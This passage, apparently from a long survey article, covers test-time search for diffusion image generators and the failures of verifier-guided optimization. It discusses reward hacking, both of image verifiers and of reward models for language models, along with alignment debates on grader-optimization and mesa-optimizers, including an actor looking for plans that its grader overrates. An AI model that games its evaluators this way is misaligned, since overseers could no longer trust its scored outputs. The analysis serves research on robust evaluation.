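All these methods use the verifier's score for the clean-image estimate in place of the value of a half-finished picture. Jain and colleagues point out that this makes two approximations. It treats the logarithm of an average of exponentials as an ordinary average, then treats the average score of the possible pictures as the score of the average picture. The second approximation can be badly wrong. If a noisy array could still become a bridge with two piers or three, every finished version might score well. But the clean-image estimate blends them into a bridge with five faint piers, which no run would produce and which the verifier may score poorly.

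To measure the error, Jain and colleagues trained a diffusion model on points in a plane. The clean-image estimates were quite accurate near the end of denoising but no better than random at the highest noise levels. They then completed each noisy state in a set 1,000 times to get reference values. The usual estimate was far from these values, and generally farther at higher noise. Completing the state once and scoring the result didn't solve the problem either, because a single completion may be lucky or unlucky.

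How early a score becomes useful depends on what it measures. Guimarães and Perona say that pruning after a quarter of the steps worked because layout and other coarse features are largely settled by then. They expect smaller gains for qualities that depend on late detail, such as visual appeal. A verifier could probably count the panels of the bridge diagram long before it could check whether the deck touches its piers.

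One remedy is to score a cleaner preview. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) copies each particle, runs the copy through a few coarse denoising steps, and scores the result, leaving the original in place. Sabour (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, uses a network that jumps from a noisy state to the end of its path, and adds the gradient of the score at that endpoint. This method could produce pictures of clocks showing a precise time, which the methods it was compared with failed to do.

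The other remedy is to train the verifier on noisy images. Singhal and colleagues used four particles and gradients to steer a generator towards particular ImageNet categories, such as a breed of dog. The finished images had an average probability of 0.65 of belonging to the right category when an ordinary classifier scored the clean-image estimates, and 0.88 with a classifier trained on noisy images.

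### Judging latents after a few steps

In 2026, several groups built verifiers that score latents without first decoding them into pictures. The verifier in *LatSearch* (2026) takes a partly denoised video latent, the prompt and the step number, and predicts the finished video's visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. Only finished videos come with scores, so the training procedure passes each score back to earlier latents according to how closely they resemble the final one. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) builds a verifier from a diffusion model's own internal features. The verifier's accuracy varied with the noise level and the dataset, and combining several noise levels gave steadier scores.

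*Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* gets useful verdicts after only 6 of 28 steps by checking where the picture will change, which is easier than judging the finished image. An image editor starts from an existing picture and an instruction, such as to make a parked plane take off. The method, called VeriLatent, predicts the final latent and compares it with the original, patch by patch, to find the areas that will change. It marks those areas on the original picture, and a vision-language model judges whether they fit the instruction. This catches edits that change nothing or change the wrong object, but it gives little indication of how good the result will look.

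The loop tries noises in batches of eight, up to 32, until four of them pass. It then finishes those four, and a vision-language model picks the best. If the first batch is enough, as it was for most instructions, this takes 8 × 6 + 4 × 22 = 136 function evaluations. With the editor FLUX.1 Kontext, the average was 162, against 896 for best-of-32. The score for following the instruction was 7.64, compared with 7.13 for best-of-32 and 6.55 for a single attempt. Part of that gain came from a language model that rewrote the instructions. Without it, the score was 7.32, still above best-of-32. Visual quality was marginally lower than with best-of-32. Comparing latents requires an original picture, so the method doesn't carry over directly to drawing a bridge from a prompt.

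### Searching a tree of noises

Particle methods never return to an earlier denoising step, so if all four bridge diagrams have a floating deck by the third checkpoint, the loop can only choose among them. A tree search can go back and branch from an earlier step. In January 2025, the review *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* noted that relatively few studies had tried this with diffusion models.

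*Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) models denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. The state is the prompt, the current noisy picture and the step number. The action is the noise to add, and the sampler then computes the next state. The reward is zero until the picture is finished, when it equals the verifier's score. With four candidate noises at each of 18 steps, there are 4¹⁸ possible paths, or about 69 billion.

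Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play board games, samples some of these paths. It follows a path to the end, scores the finished picture, and uses the score to decide which branches to explore next. Ramesh and Mardani compared it with a method that treats each step as a separate problem. At every step, that method tries four noises in each of 20 rounds and keeps the one whose clean-image estimate scores best. Forty percent of the candidates are entirely new, and the rest are close to the current best.

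On small ImageNet pictures, a classifier gave the right category an average probability of 0.38 for pictures generated without search. Tree search raised this to 0.97 with 3,888 function evaluations, and the short-sighted method raised it to 0.99 with 1,440. Ignoring later steps did no harm here, perhaps because the tree search could choose only among four noises fixed in advance at each step, while the short-sighted method could try eighty and move away from the kind of noise that the generator normally receives. Moving away from that noise also frees the method from the limit on best-of-n, which can make a picture at most n times as likely.

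These figures overstate how well the methods work. The classifier that measured success also guided the search. The best-of-n baseline reached 0.55 with only four pictures, while 1,440 evaluations would have been enough to generate eighty. When Guimarães and Perona gave the short-sighted method the same budget as best-of-4, it did worse on all three generators. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored 47.8 percent on GenEval, against 54.2 percent for best-of-4. It even did worse on ImageReward, the score it was trying to maximize. The method may need a larger budget than four pictures to improve on best-of-n.

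Diffusion Tree Sampling, the method of Jain and colleagues, addresses the unreliable early scores by relying only on finished pictures. Its tree starts from pure noise, and each branch is a possible denoising step. The loop repeats four operations:

- **Selection:** it walks down the tree, favouring branches with high estimated values.
- **Expansion:** where a state has room for another branch, it adds one with fresh noise.
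- **Rollout:** it lets the generator finish the picture from there and keeps the whole path in the tree.
- **Backup:** it scores the finished picture and updates the value of every state on the path.

The backup uses the definition of Vₜ given above. If a state has two branches with values of 0 and 2, and λ is 1, its value becomes ln((1 + e²)/2), or about 1.43. If one branch in a hundred has a value of 2 and the others have a value of 0, the state's value is about 0.06. A rare high score therefore has little influence on where the search goes next. With unlimited rollouts, the method samples exactly from the tilted distribution.

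A variant that searches for a single high-scoring picture matched best-of-n with up to five times less computation, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ImageReward. This result, too, was measured with the score that guided the search. Unlike best-of-n and the particle methods, both this method and Monte Carlo tree search use the scores of finished pictures to guide the rest of the search. If most pictures of a bridge that branch from a certain point in the denoising process end up with a floating deck, and the verifier penalises this, the search will start to avoid that point.

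### Generators that build a picture from codes

Some image generators are autoregressive. Instead of denoising, they produce a picture as a sequence of discrete codes, as a language model produces text. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, argue that such generators are better suited to search, because the search can discard a poor beginning early and reuse the computation behind a good one.

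The beam search uses Infinity, a 2-billion-parameter model that builds a picture in 13 passes, from coarse to fine. The search keeps three partial pictures. At each pass, it extends each of them in five ways, finishes all fifteen, and keeps the three beginnings that led to the best-scoring results. The verifier therefore scores only finished pictures. Over 13 passes, the search scores 195 pictures. Generating 195 pictures separately takes 195 × 13 = 2,535 passes, but the beam search reuses the beginnings and needs only 1,365, or 46 percent fewer.

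The saving in computation is probably smaller than that. The search reuses only the coarser passes, and all 195 candidates still go through the finest pass, which produces the most codes. The verifier also scores just as many pictures. The strongest verifier in the study took 500 milliseconds per picture, while Infinity took 800 milliseconds to generate one.

On T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench, the search raised Infinity's results by about 11 points on average. Ma and colleagues had gained about 6 points with FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters, and Infinity ended up ahead in all six categories. But Riise and colleagues used a large vision-language model as the verifier and scored 195 pictures per prompt, while Ma and colleagues scored 64. In Riise and colleagues' own control, plain best-of-195 with the same generator and verifier raised the average from 0.50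 to 0.60, and beam search raised it to 0.61. Nearly all the gain in quality therefore came from choosing among many pictures with a good verifier, and reuse mainly reduced the computation needed.

Beam search had a clearer advantage on ImageReward, the score it was optimizing. On DrawBench, it scored 1.59 with 1,365 passes, while best-of-390 scored 1.52 with 5,070.

### Selected inputs and altered steps

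Under resampling, the verifier affects only which half-finished bridges the generator continues. Given the same half-finished bridge and the same noise, the generator takes the same next step whether the verifier measures human preference or brightness. The generator takes every step without the verifier's help, so we can still say which part proposed the picture and which part judged it. Unlike in best-of-n, the verifier judges each picture several times, and each judgment affects what the generator works on next.

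Gradient guidance removes this separation. The next state is the sum of a term from the network and a term from the verifier's gradient, so replacing the verifier changes the step itself, even if the half-finished bridge and the noise are the same. When the verifier scores the clean-image estimate, the gradient also depends on the generator, because the computer has to trace the score back through the denoising network to find which changes to the noisy picture would raise it. The corrected picture is then the generator's input at the next step, so the process never produces a version of the bridge that the generator proposed alone and the verifier then judged.

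## What happens when the search exploits the verifier's mistakes

A search optimizes the verifier's score, which may differ from what the user wanted, whether it picks among finished pictures or follows a gradient. If the verifier overrates crisp linework, a longer search will find a bridge diagram with crisper lines, but the deck may still be drawn with nothing supporting it. This is verifier hacking, which much of the literature calls reward hacking or over-optimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone optimizes for it.

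### The winner is partly lucky

In the simplest model, each picture has a true quality Q, and the verifier gives it a score S = Q + E, where E is the verifier's error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search draws 100 pictures and keeps the one with the highest score.

The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. Scores are more spread out than that, because the variances of quality and error add up to 2, which gives a standard deviation of √2. The winner's expected score is therefore 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of any score is quality:

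E[Q | S] = S/2

The winning picture's expected quality is about 1.77, and the other half of its score is luck. A perfect verifier would have found a picture with an expected quality of 2.51, and would have needed only 16 pictures to reach 1.77. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

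With a different amount of error, the expected quality is ρ times what a perfect verifier would achieve, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. In the example, ρ is 0.71. For bell curves, the chance that the verifier prefers the better of two random pictures is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

which is 75 percent here. The general-purpose scorers compared earlier agreed with people between 60 and 79 percent of the time, so the example is fairly realistic. Put through the same formula, CLIP's 60.3 percent corresponds to an expected quality of about 0.8 for the best of 100, and PickScore's 79.0 percent to about 2.0. These are rough conversions, because human choices are noisy too and a verifier's errors need not follow a bell curve.

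*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of loss regressional Goodhart. It makes search less efficient but never harmful, because the winner's expected quality keeps rising with n.

### Rare, large errors

Now suppose the verifier is exact for 99 percent of pictures but gives the other 1 percent a score of 10, whatever their quality. If a search draws any of these, it selects one of them, and the expected quality of that picture is only average, or 0. The chance of drawing none in n pictures is 0.99ⁿ, so the expected quality of the selected picture is 0.99ⁿ times what it would be with a perfect verifier.

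| Pictures | Perfect verifier | Bell-curve error | Exact, but 1% of pictures score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 2.15 | 0.02 |

The verifier with rare errors does better than the one with constant small errors when the search covers 25 pictures, but hardly better than choosing at random when it covers 500. Yet it picks the better of two random pictures 99 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the other verifier. Researchers usually evaluate verifiers on pairs of ordinary pictures, and such tests would rank these two in the wrong order for a large search.

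The general theory concerns the tails of the quality and error distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that, when the error is independent of quality, a search can safely optimize without limit if the error has a light tail, but should hold back if the tail is heavy. A very high score usually has a single extreme cause, and if errors have the heavier tail, that cause is nearly always an error. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), more optimization stays useful if quality has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier by comparison.

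El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), find only a very weak effect when errors follow a bell curve, but when errors follow a power law, a higher score can go with lower quality. In one case they construct, the error averages zero and has limited variance, yet expected quality falls without bound as the score rises.

A KL penalty, which discourages the search from moving away from the generator's usual output, does not always help. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the verifier's error has a heavy tail, some policies get arbitrarily high scores despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. These policies make hugely overrated outputs slightly more common, which raises the average score a lot and the penalty very little. Many image verifiers have a maximum score, which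 rules out unlimited errors, but the table shows that a limited error can still ruin a search.

Light-tailed errors are not enough to protect the search if the size of the error depends on quality. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a verifier is exact except on pictures with quality between -1 and 1, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. In a large search, the winner is nearly always one of these middling pictures with a lucky error, so its expected quality stays below 1. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the assumption that error is independent of quality, analyses a case in which quality falls as the score rises, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Independence is a doubtful assumption for image verifiers, since an aesthetic predictor that overrates stylised pictures will make its largest errors on them.

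### How many candidates are too many

Huang, Khalaf and their colleagues studied over-optimization in best-of-n for language models. They treat the generator as a black box, so their mathematics also applies to images.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far the winner's expected quality falls short of an ideal. Up to a constant factor,

shortfall ≤ R · C · ln(R/ε) / n + √(n · ε²)

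Here R is the highest possible quality, ε² is the verifier's mean squared error on ordinary outputs, and C measures how rarely the generator produces the ideal ones. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain something good. The second term grows because best-of-n selection can make an output up to n times as likely. The verifier's mean squared error on selected outputs is therefore at most nε², and its average error is at most ε√n.

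The second term describes a worst case. The two imperfect verifiers in the table have almost the same mean squared error, 1.00 and 1.01, so with 100 pictures the limit on the average error is about 10 for both. But the bell-curve verifier overrates its winner by 1.77 on average, while the one with rare errors overrates it by about 6.3. Huang and colleagues prove that for any n and any small ε there are cases in which best-of-n falls short by roughly √(n · ε²). A verifier won't necessarily fail in a large search, and its mean squared error alone can't show whether it will.

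The experiments used 8,192 candidates per question. On school mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent when the verifer had 1.4 billion parameters. With three larger verifiers, it raised accuracy by 4.1, 12.1 and 13.1 percent. The failure therefore depended on the verifier, and a good verifier still improved accuracy with far more candidates than image searches usually use.

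Huang and colleagues also propose an alternative that accepts a candidate with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. In the tilted distribution with λ at 1, a lead of 10 points multiplies a picture's relative probability by about 22,000. Under the alternative, the weight grows only linearly, so one absurdly high score has less influence. They prove that the method's expected quality can't fall below a fixed level as n grows. It raised accuracy by 0.9 percent with the weakest verifier, where best-of-n had lowered it, but did slightly worse than best-of-n with the strongest.

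According to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, the curve of true quality against n turns at most once. Quality can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They call the peak in the rise-then-fall case the hacking threshold. They state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general, because the curve can turn twice if quality rises, falls and rises again as the score increases. When the curve has a single peak, an engineer can find it by collecting true ratings for a sample of outputs and calculating the n at which further selection stops helping.

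Soft best-of-n also helps. It draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · score), as in particle resampling. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made a verifier misleading only for the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also tried verifiers trained on simulated preferences. When a verifier was always at odds with the true reward, not searching at all worked best.

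### Optimizing the noise until the fly disappears

The clearest failures with images come from noise optimization, which uses the gradient of the score to change the noise in a way that raises the score. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied an existing method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In each of 50 rounds, the program generates an image in 100 steps, scores it and adjusts the noise.

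Given a prompt for a fly and an aesthetic predictor as the verifier, DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly. With a verifier that rewarded darkness, the picture turned almost completely black and the white cat from the prompt vanished. When the goal was a small compressed file, a blue pig faded into a nearly blank image. Darkness and file size are deliberately crude goals, and a black picture fully meets the goal of darkness. The fly example is stronger evidence because people do use aesthetic predictors to choose pictures.

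*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes similar damage with PickScore as the verifier and Stable Diffusion XL as the generator. The image collapses within about 30 rounds of DNO, which the paper attributes to verifiers that react too strongly to fine, high-frequency patterns. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, where optimization reaches cases in which the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds.

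DNO penalises unusual noise, but Zhai and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Their method, MIRA, penalises changes in the pictures instead. It subtracts from the score an estimate of the KL divergence between the pictures the generator produces from the optimized noise and those it produces from the original noise, with the same prompt. To measure how far each method's pictures had drifted from the generator's usual ones, they used CMMD, a statistic that compares two collections of images. DNO's pictures scored 0.281 and MIRA's 0.063, where lower means less drift. Their estimate of the divergence also rose round after round with DNO and stayed near zero with MIRA, but CMMD is the fairer test because MIRA directly minimises that estimate.

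People preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's, even though MIRA's had lower aesthetic scores. In a study with 100 participants, MIRA won 80.3 percent of comparisons. Its advantage was smaller in two further studies, which used more complex prompts and HPSv2 as the verifier. It won 55.75 percent of comparisons with DNO on Stable Diffusion XL, and 63.35 percent with another noise optimizer, ReNO, on the faster SDXL-Turbo. The cause of the difference is unclear because the generator, the verifier and the prompts all changed after the first study. The 80.3 percent figure may not hold for newer systems.

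Best-of-n did well by comparison. Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA the same running time as best-of-50 and asked GPT-4o to judge the results for 45 animal prompts. MIRA won 53 percent of the comparisons, close to a tie, when the verifier was the aesthetic score, but it won 80 percent for darkness and 82 percent for brightness. Fifty ordinary pictures of a cat will include some attractive ones but probably no very dark ones. Zhai and colleagues describe best-of-n as harder to hack but less flexible, which fits the limit on how far it can shift the odds, a limit that noise optimization doesn't have.

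Training a generator on a verifier's scores can also lead it to exploit the verifier's mistakes. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that images with unrealistic artifacts get high scores across several types of verifier. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that a KL penalty mainly delays such artifacts.

### When a loop may stop

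A loop that stops at the first picture to pass a check has a related problem. Suppose the generator cannot draw a buildable five-stage bridge, and the verifier wrongly passes 2 percent of faulty diagrams. In up to fifty attempts, the chance that the loop returns a faulty diagram is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, even though the verifier is right about 98 percent of the diagrams. The risk is greater if the loop uses earlier verdicts to choose what to try next, because later candidates then become more likely to pass, whether or not the bridges they show are more buildable.

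*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a stopping rule for this situation. The rule limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted candidates that a more trustworthy but more resource-intensive check would reject. If the loop returns a single candidate, this rate is the chance that the candidate is bad. The rule requires records of earlier runs in which the more trustworthy check has labelled every candidate.

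At each round, the rule mixes the new candidate's recent scores with those of candidates from the same round of earlier runs that turned out to be bad. It then spreads a bet of one unit of money over all m candidates in the mix, without using information about which one is new. The bet pays m times the amount placed on the new candidate. If that candidate is bad, its scores look like the others', so the average payoff is at most 1. A large payoff is therefore evidence that the candidate is good.

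To accept a first candidate in round t, the payoff must reach

1 / (α · γₜ)

where α is the permitted false discovery rate and γₜ is the share of the error budget assigned to that round. With α at 10 percent and a budget spread evenly over fifty rounds, the bar is 500. The payoff can't exceed m, so this simple version needs at least 499 known failures from the same round before it can accept anything. Hegazy and colleagues reduce this burden by using the labelled runs to calibrate a more generous budget.

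The guarantee holds however the generator adapts to earlier verdicts, as long as new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Switching to a new generator or a different mix of prompts would break that condition. The rule doesn't improve the verifier, so a loop with a poor verifier may often end without accepting anything. Hegazy and colleagues tested the rule on synthetic data and on protein design, where a fast structure predictor served as the verifier and AlphaFold 3 as the slower check. For bridge diagrams, the slower check could be an engineer who labels a few hundred past runs.

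### Are generated faces evidence that optimization is safe?

An argument about how much these failures should worry anyone about more capable systems began with a passage in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). Grace was discussing Eliezer Yudkowsky's older claim that human values are fragile. On his view, if a description of what people value leaves out one component, such as their dislike of boredom, a system that pursues the rest might create a terrible future. Grace replied that one could call human faces fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but systems that learn from pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose. She suggested that if AI learned human values as well as it had learned faces, the remaining errors might be small.

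Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that the relevant test was whether the most face-like image possible would look human. The disagreement that followed was in part about what "most face-like" meant. One commenter took it to mean the generator's most probable face, and pointed out that this looks normal. Soares's defenders took it to mean the image that a model that recognises faces would score highest, and they expected that image to look grotesque.

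Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, objected that diffusion models don't look for such an image. They sample from the distribution of realistic pictures that fit a description, and more computation makes the samples more realistic. Cannell compared maximizing a recogniser's score to DeepDream, an early technique known for its hallucinatory images, and argued that modern generators had replaced it with something better. He saw the danger as a generator becoming more capable than its verifier, so that someone who asks for a happy person gets a flawless picture of a corpse. The remedy would be to keep improving the verifier along with the generator.

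The AI researcher Leo Gao, posting as leogao, agreed that diffusion models do not maximize face-likeness, and said that this made them a poor comparison. Someone who wants an extremely good essay, rather than a typical one, needs a judge that stays reliable under strong optimization pressure. He argued that guiding a diffusion model towards a score does apply such pressure, and that the results look realistic only because the method also keeps them close to typical images. This restriction lowers their quality, and it would fail when someone wants something unusual. He predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would be very hard to guide towards good faces. He thought the same restriction would be fatal for planning, since the best plans may be unlike anything people have done before.

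Cannell's description of sampling is correct, and it fits the experiments in which extra denoising steps improved pictures or made little difference. Best-of-n at ordinary sizes also fits his view, since searches over 96 candidates raised the outside grader's scores with every verifier that Ma and colleagues tried. But Cannell also said that more optimization makes results worse only in fairly contrived cases. The experiment in which the fly vanished contradicts that, because it used an ordinary diffusion model and an ordinary aesthetic predictor as the verifier. More computation is harmless when it goes to denoising, but it can destroy the picture when it goes to a gradient search against a fixed verifier.

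MIRA supports leogao's explanation of why guided pictures usually look normal, because a penalty for leaving the generator's usual range was enough to prevent most of the damage. The penalty lowered the score, but people preferred the lower-scoring pictures, so at moderate strength it improved quality. Zhai and colleagues found that too strong a penalty left the pictures under-optimized.

His claim about unusual goals should distinguish strange requests from results that the generator can hardly produce. Others in the discussion pointed out that image models draw scenes that surely never appeared in their training data. MIRA's penalty allows this, because it compares pictures for the same prompt. In one of Zhai and colleagues' examples, MIRA drew a totem pole made of cats more literally than ReNO did. But if the generator almost never draws what the prompt describes, such as a buildable bridge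 that turns up once in a million attempts, staying close to its usual output rules out success. Leogao's test with faces removed from the training data would address this case directly, but the MIRA experiments, which mostly used prompts for familiar animals and objects, do not.

Leogao added that even many perfect human labellers would not solve the problem, because a system could learn to produce results that only look good to them. Searches over images give limited evidence on this point, because anyone who looks carefully can see a floating deck, while a plan can go wrong in ways that no inspection of it would reveal.

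### Does a grader invite attack?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument about systems in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. If the actor's basic aim is a high grade, it has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner called this grader-optimization and contrasted it with using a grader as a tool. For example, an agent that wants diamonds may use its own estimate of how many diamonds a plan will yield, but it doesn't want to corrupt that estimate, whereas an agent that wants a high estimate might study the estimator for weaknesses.

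Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned the distinction. Turner had sketched his preferred kind of agent as a program that repeatedly modified a plan and kept the changes its own evaluation favoured. Shah asked why that wasn't grader-optimization too. In both designs, a model's evaluation determines which plan is chosen, so the danger seems to depend on how well that model detects plans that exploit its mistakes.

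Turner acknowledged that he had no satisfactory definition, but replied that where the plans come from also matters. He argued that an actor trained to get high grades would learn to propose tricks against the grader, while one trained to obtain diamonds would learn to propose ways of getting diamonds. He said an agent is more than a source of plans and a grading procedure that an engineer can swap at will. Shah agreed that training histories matter, but answered that Turner's case then depended on how the agents came about, which Turner's distinction between the two designs had left out.

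In a best-of-n image search, an engineer can freely swap the generator or the verifier, because the generator need not have been trained with the verifier. Under Turner's definition, such a generator has no motive to fool anything. The bell-curve model shows that the search still favours overrated images, so a verifier's errors can do harm even when no part of the system seeks them out. That supports Shah's emphasis on the verifier's quality. But the comparison between search methods supports Turner's point that the source of the candidates matters. Noise optimization and best-of-n can use the same flawed aesthetic predictor. Noise optimization follows the predictor's gradient towards higher scores, including mistaken ones, while best-of-n encounters the predictor's errors only as often as the generator happens to produce images that trigger them.

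## Definitions of planning and agency, applied to an image search

Grader-optimization lacks a satisfactory definition, but "optimizer", "planner" and "agent" have several each, and these disagree about image searches. Three cases bring out the differences:

- **The generator alone** draws one five-stage bridge diagram from a prompt and an array of noise.
- **The best-of-n loop** has the generator draw fifty diagrams and returns the one with the highest verifier score.
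- **The building case** adds construction machines that carry out the panels of the returned diagram in order. They send no information back to the loop.

### Searching for a high score

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer is the designer, who searched through possible caps for one that worked.

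The best-of-n loop meets every part of this definition. The possibilities are the fifty diagrams, the verifier supplies the objective, and the loop compares the scores. The definition doesn't require a large search or a worthwhile objective, so a search for the brightest picture also qualifies.

Hubinger and colleagues treat planning algorithms as one kind of optimizer. Their example is a network that predicts the outcomes of potential plans and searches for one it predicts will produce a desired result. By that standard, a search that ends with a picture is an optimizer over pictures but not a planner. In the building case, the candidates are plans because the machines will carry one out, so whether the system is planning depends on the verifier. A verifier that estimates whether the half-built bridge would stand after each stage is predicting outcomes. If the verifier only rates linework,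 the machines follow a plan whose outcome no part of the system has predicted.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimizer" covers two things. The first is selection, a process that constructs an option, gets direct feedback on it and tries others. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. Best-of-n fits closely, since the 49 losing diagrams use computation but do no other harm. Demski's most basic example is a filter, which accepts some options and rejects others in a single round and is therefore a weak optimizer. Plain best-of-n is such a filter, whereas zero-order search and tree search run many rounds.

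### Optimization that took place during training

The generator compares no candidates, but training has fitted its weights to an objective. Beren Millidge has a name for this in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Direct optimization works out an answer to the case at hand, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. Amortised optimization learns a function from a collection of problems and solutions, and afterwards answers each new problem by evaluating that function. A reader of the essay proposed clearer formulas than the original ones. For direct optimization,

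g(x) = argmin over y in A of L(y)

where x is the problem, A is the set of answers that the system can explore and L is the loss. For amortised optimization,

g(x) = f_φ̂(x), with φ̂ = argmin over φ of E[L(y, f_φ(x))]

where the average E runs over the training examples. The first minimisation is over answers and happens afresh for each problem. The second is over the weights φ and happens only in training.

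In the best-of-n loop, A is the set of fifty diagrams and L is the verifier's score with its sign reversed. In the generator, x is a noisy picture, y is the noise added to it and L is the squared error. The generator is therefore an amortised optimizer for estimating noise, and its loss has no term for whether a bridge would stand. Training it on the verifier's scores would make it an amortised optimizer for those scores too. Another reader drew this parallel for language models, where picking the best of many samples is direct optimization of a reward and training on the same reward is amortised optimization.

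Millidge writes that with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortised one arrives at the best statistical summary of its data. His example is a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100. A better model would come closer to what people today would write under that title, which may well be wrong. By the same reasoning, better training on existing bridge drawings makes a generator's diagrams more typical of those drawings, including any common mistakes. The image search as a whole is a hybrid of the two kinds, similar to the Go program AlphaGo, which Millidge describes as a direct search that relies heavily on learned networks.

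In Millidge's vocabulary, the generator is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues would say that training has optimized the network, but that being optimized does not make it an optimizer, just as good design does not make a bottle cap one. They differ here only in how they use the word. Whether training has produced a network that runs its own search is a factual question. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process that found it the base optimizer. The two can have different objectives because training selects networks by their outputs, not by what they search for. A best-of-n loop searches but is not a mesa-optimizer, because a programmer wrote it.

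Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy model of when it pays to search at run time. They measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities, so picking one picture out of 64 takes 6 bits. Suppose there are N tasks that each need a completely different solution. Each task then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, where P is the total power that goes into training, x is the power of the search at run time, and f(x) is the part of P that training uses up to produce a model capable of that search. As N grows, the first term shrinks and the run-time search dominates. With a hand-written loop f(x) is zero, so best-of-64 adds 6 bits to every prompt. With a thousand prompts, training would need another 6,000 bits to match it. This overstates the advantage for pictures, because a generator that learns to draw piers can use the skill in many prompts.

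They also suggest that a hard-coded search reduces the benefit of developing one inside the network. This can only be true if the search runs during training. In plain best-of-n, the search is added after the weights are fixed, so we can't infer from it whether the generator contains a search of its own.

### Correcting along the way

Demski's second category is control, and his main example is a heat-seeking missile. It makes one flight, cannot try out alternatives, and changes its later options with every turn of its fins. Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes a missile that steers by formula because it runs no search, but Demski thinks systems start to seem agent-like at some point before they contain a search. One kind of process can also contain the other. A chess program plays one game in which every move counts, which is control, and it chooses each move by comparing many candidates,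 which is selection. In such a system, the inner search can do only as well as its model of the world allows, while the controller's success depends on what actually happens.

Building a bridge is a control problem, because there is only one bridge and a misplaced pier limits where the deck can go. In the building case, the system makes a single selection before work starts, so if a pier settles by four centimetres, the machines still carry on with the next panel. If a camera recorded the site after every stage and the loop searched again for the remaining panels, the system would be a controller with a selection process inside it, like the chess program. Raising n from fifty to five thousand would not make it a controller, because the extra diagrams would add no information about what had happened on the site.

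The generator alone looks more like a controller than a selector. It works on one noisy picture, never compares alternatives, and starts each step from the result of the last. The comparison is loose because the generator steers only an array of numbers inside the computer. Demski suspects that selection and control may be ways of analysing a system more than types of system.

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad region, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a program that computes the square root of two by repeated small corrections. If someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through, it still ends at 1.414. A team building a house is also an optimizing system, because the team will replace a wall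 that disappears overnight. Billiard balls in motion are not, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

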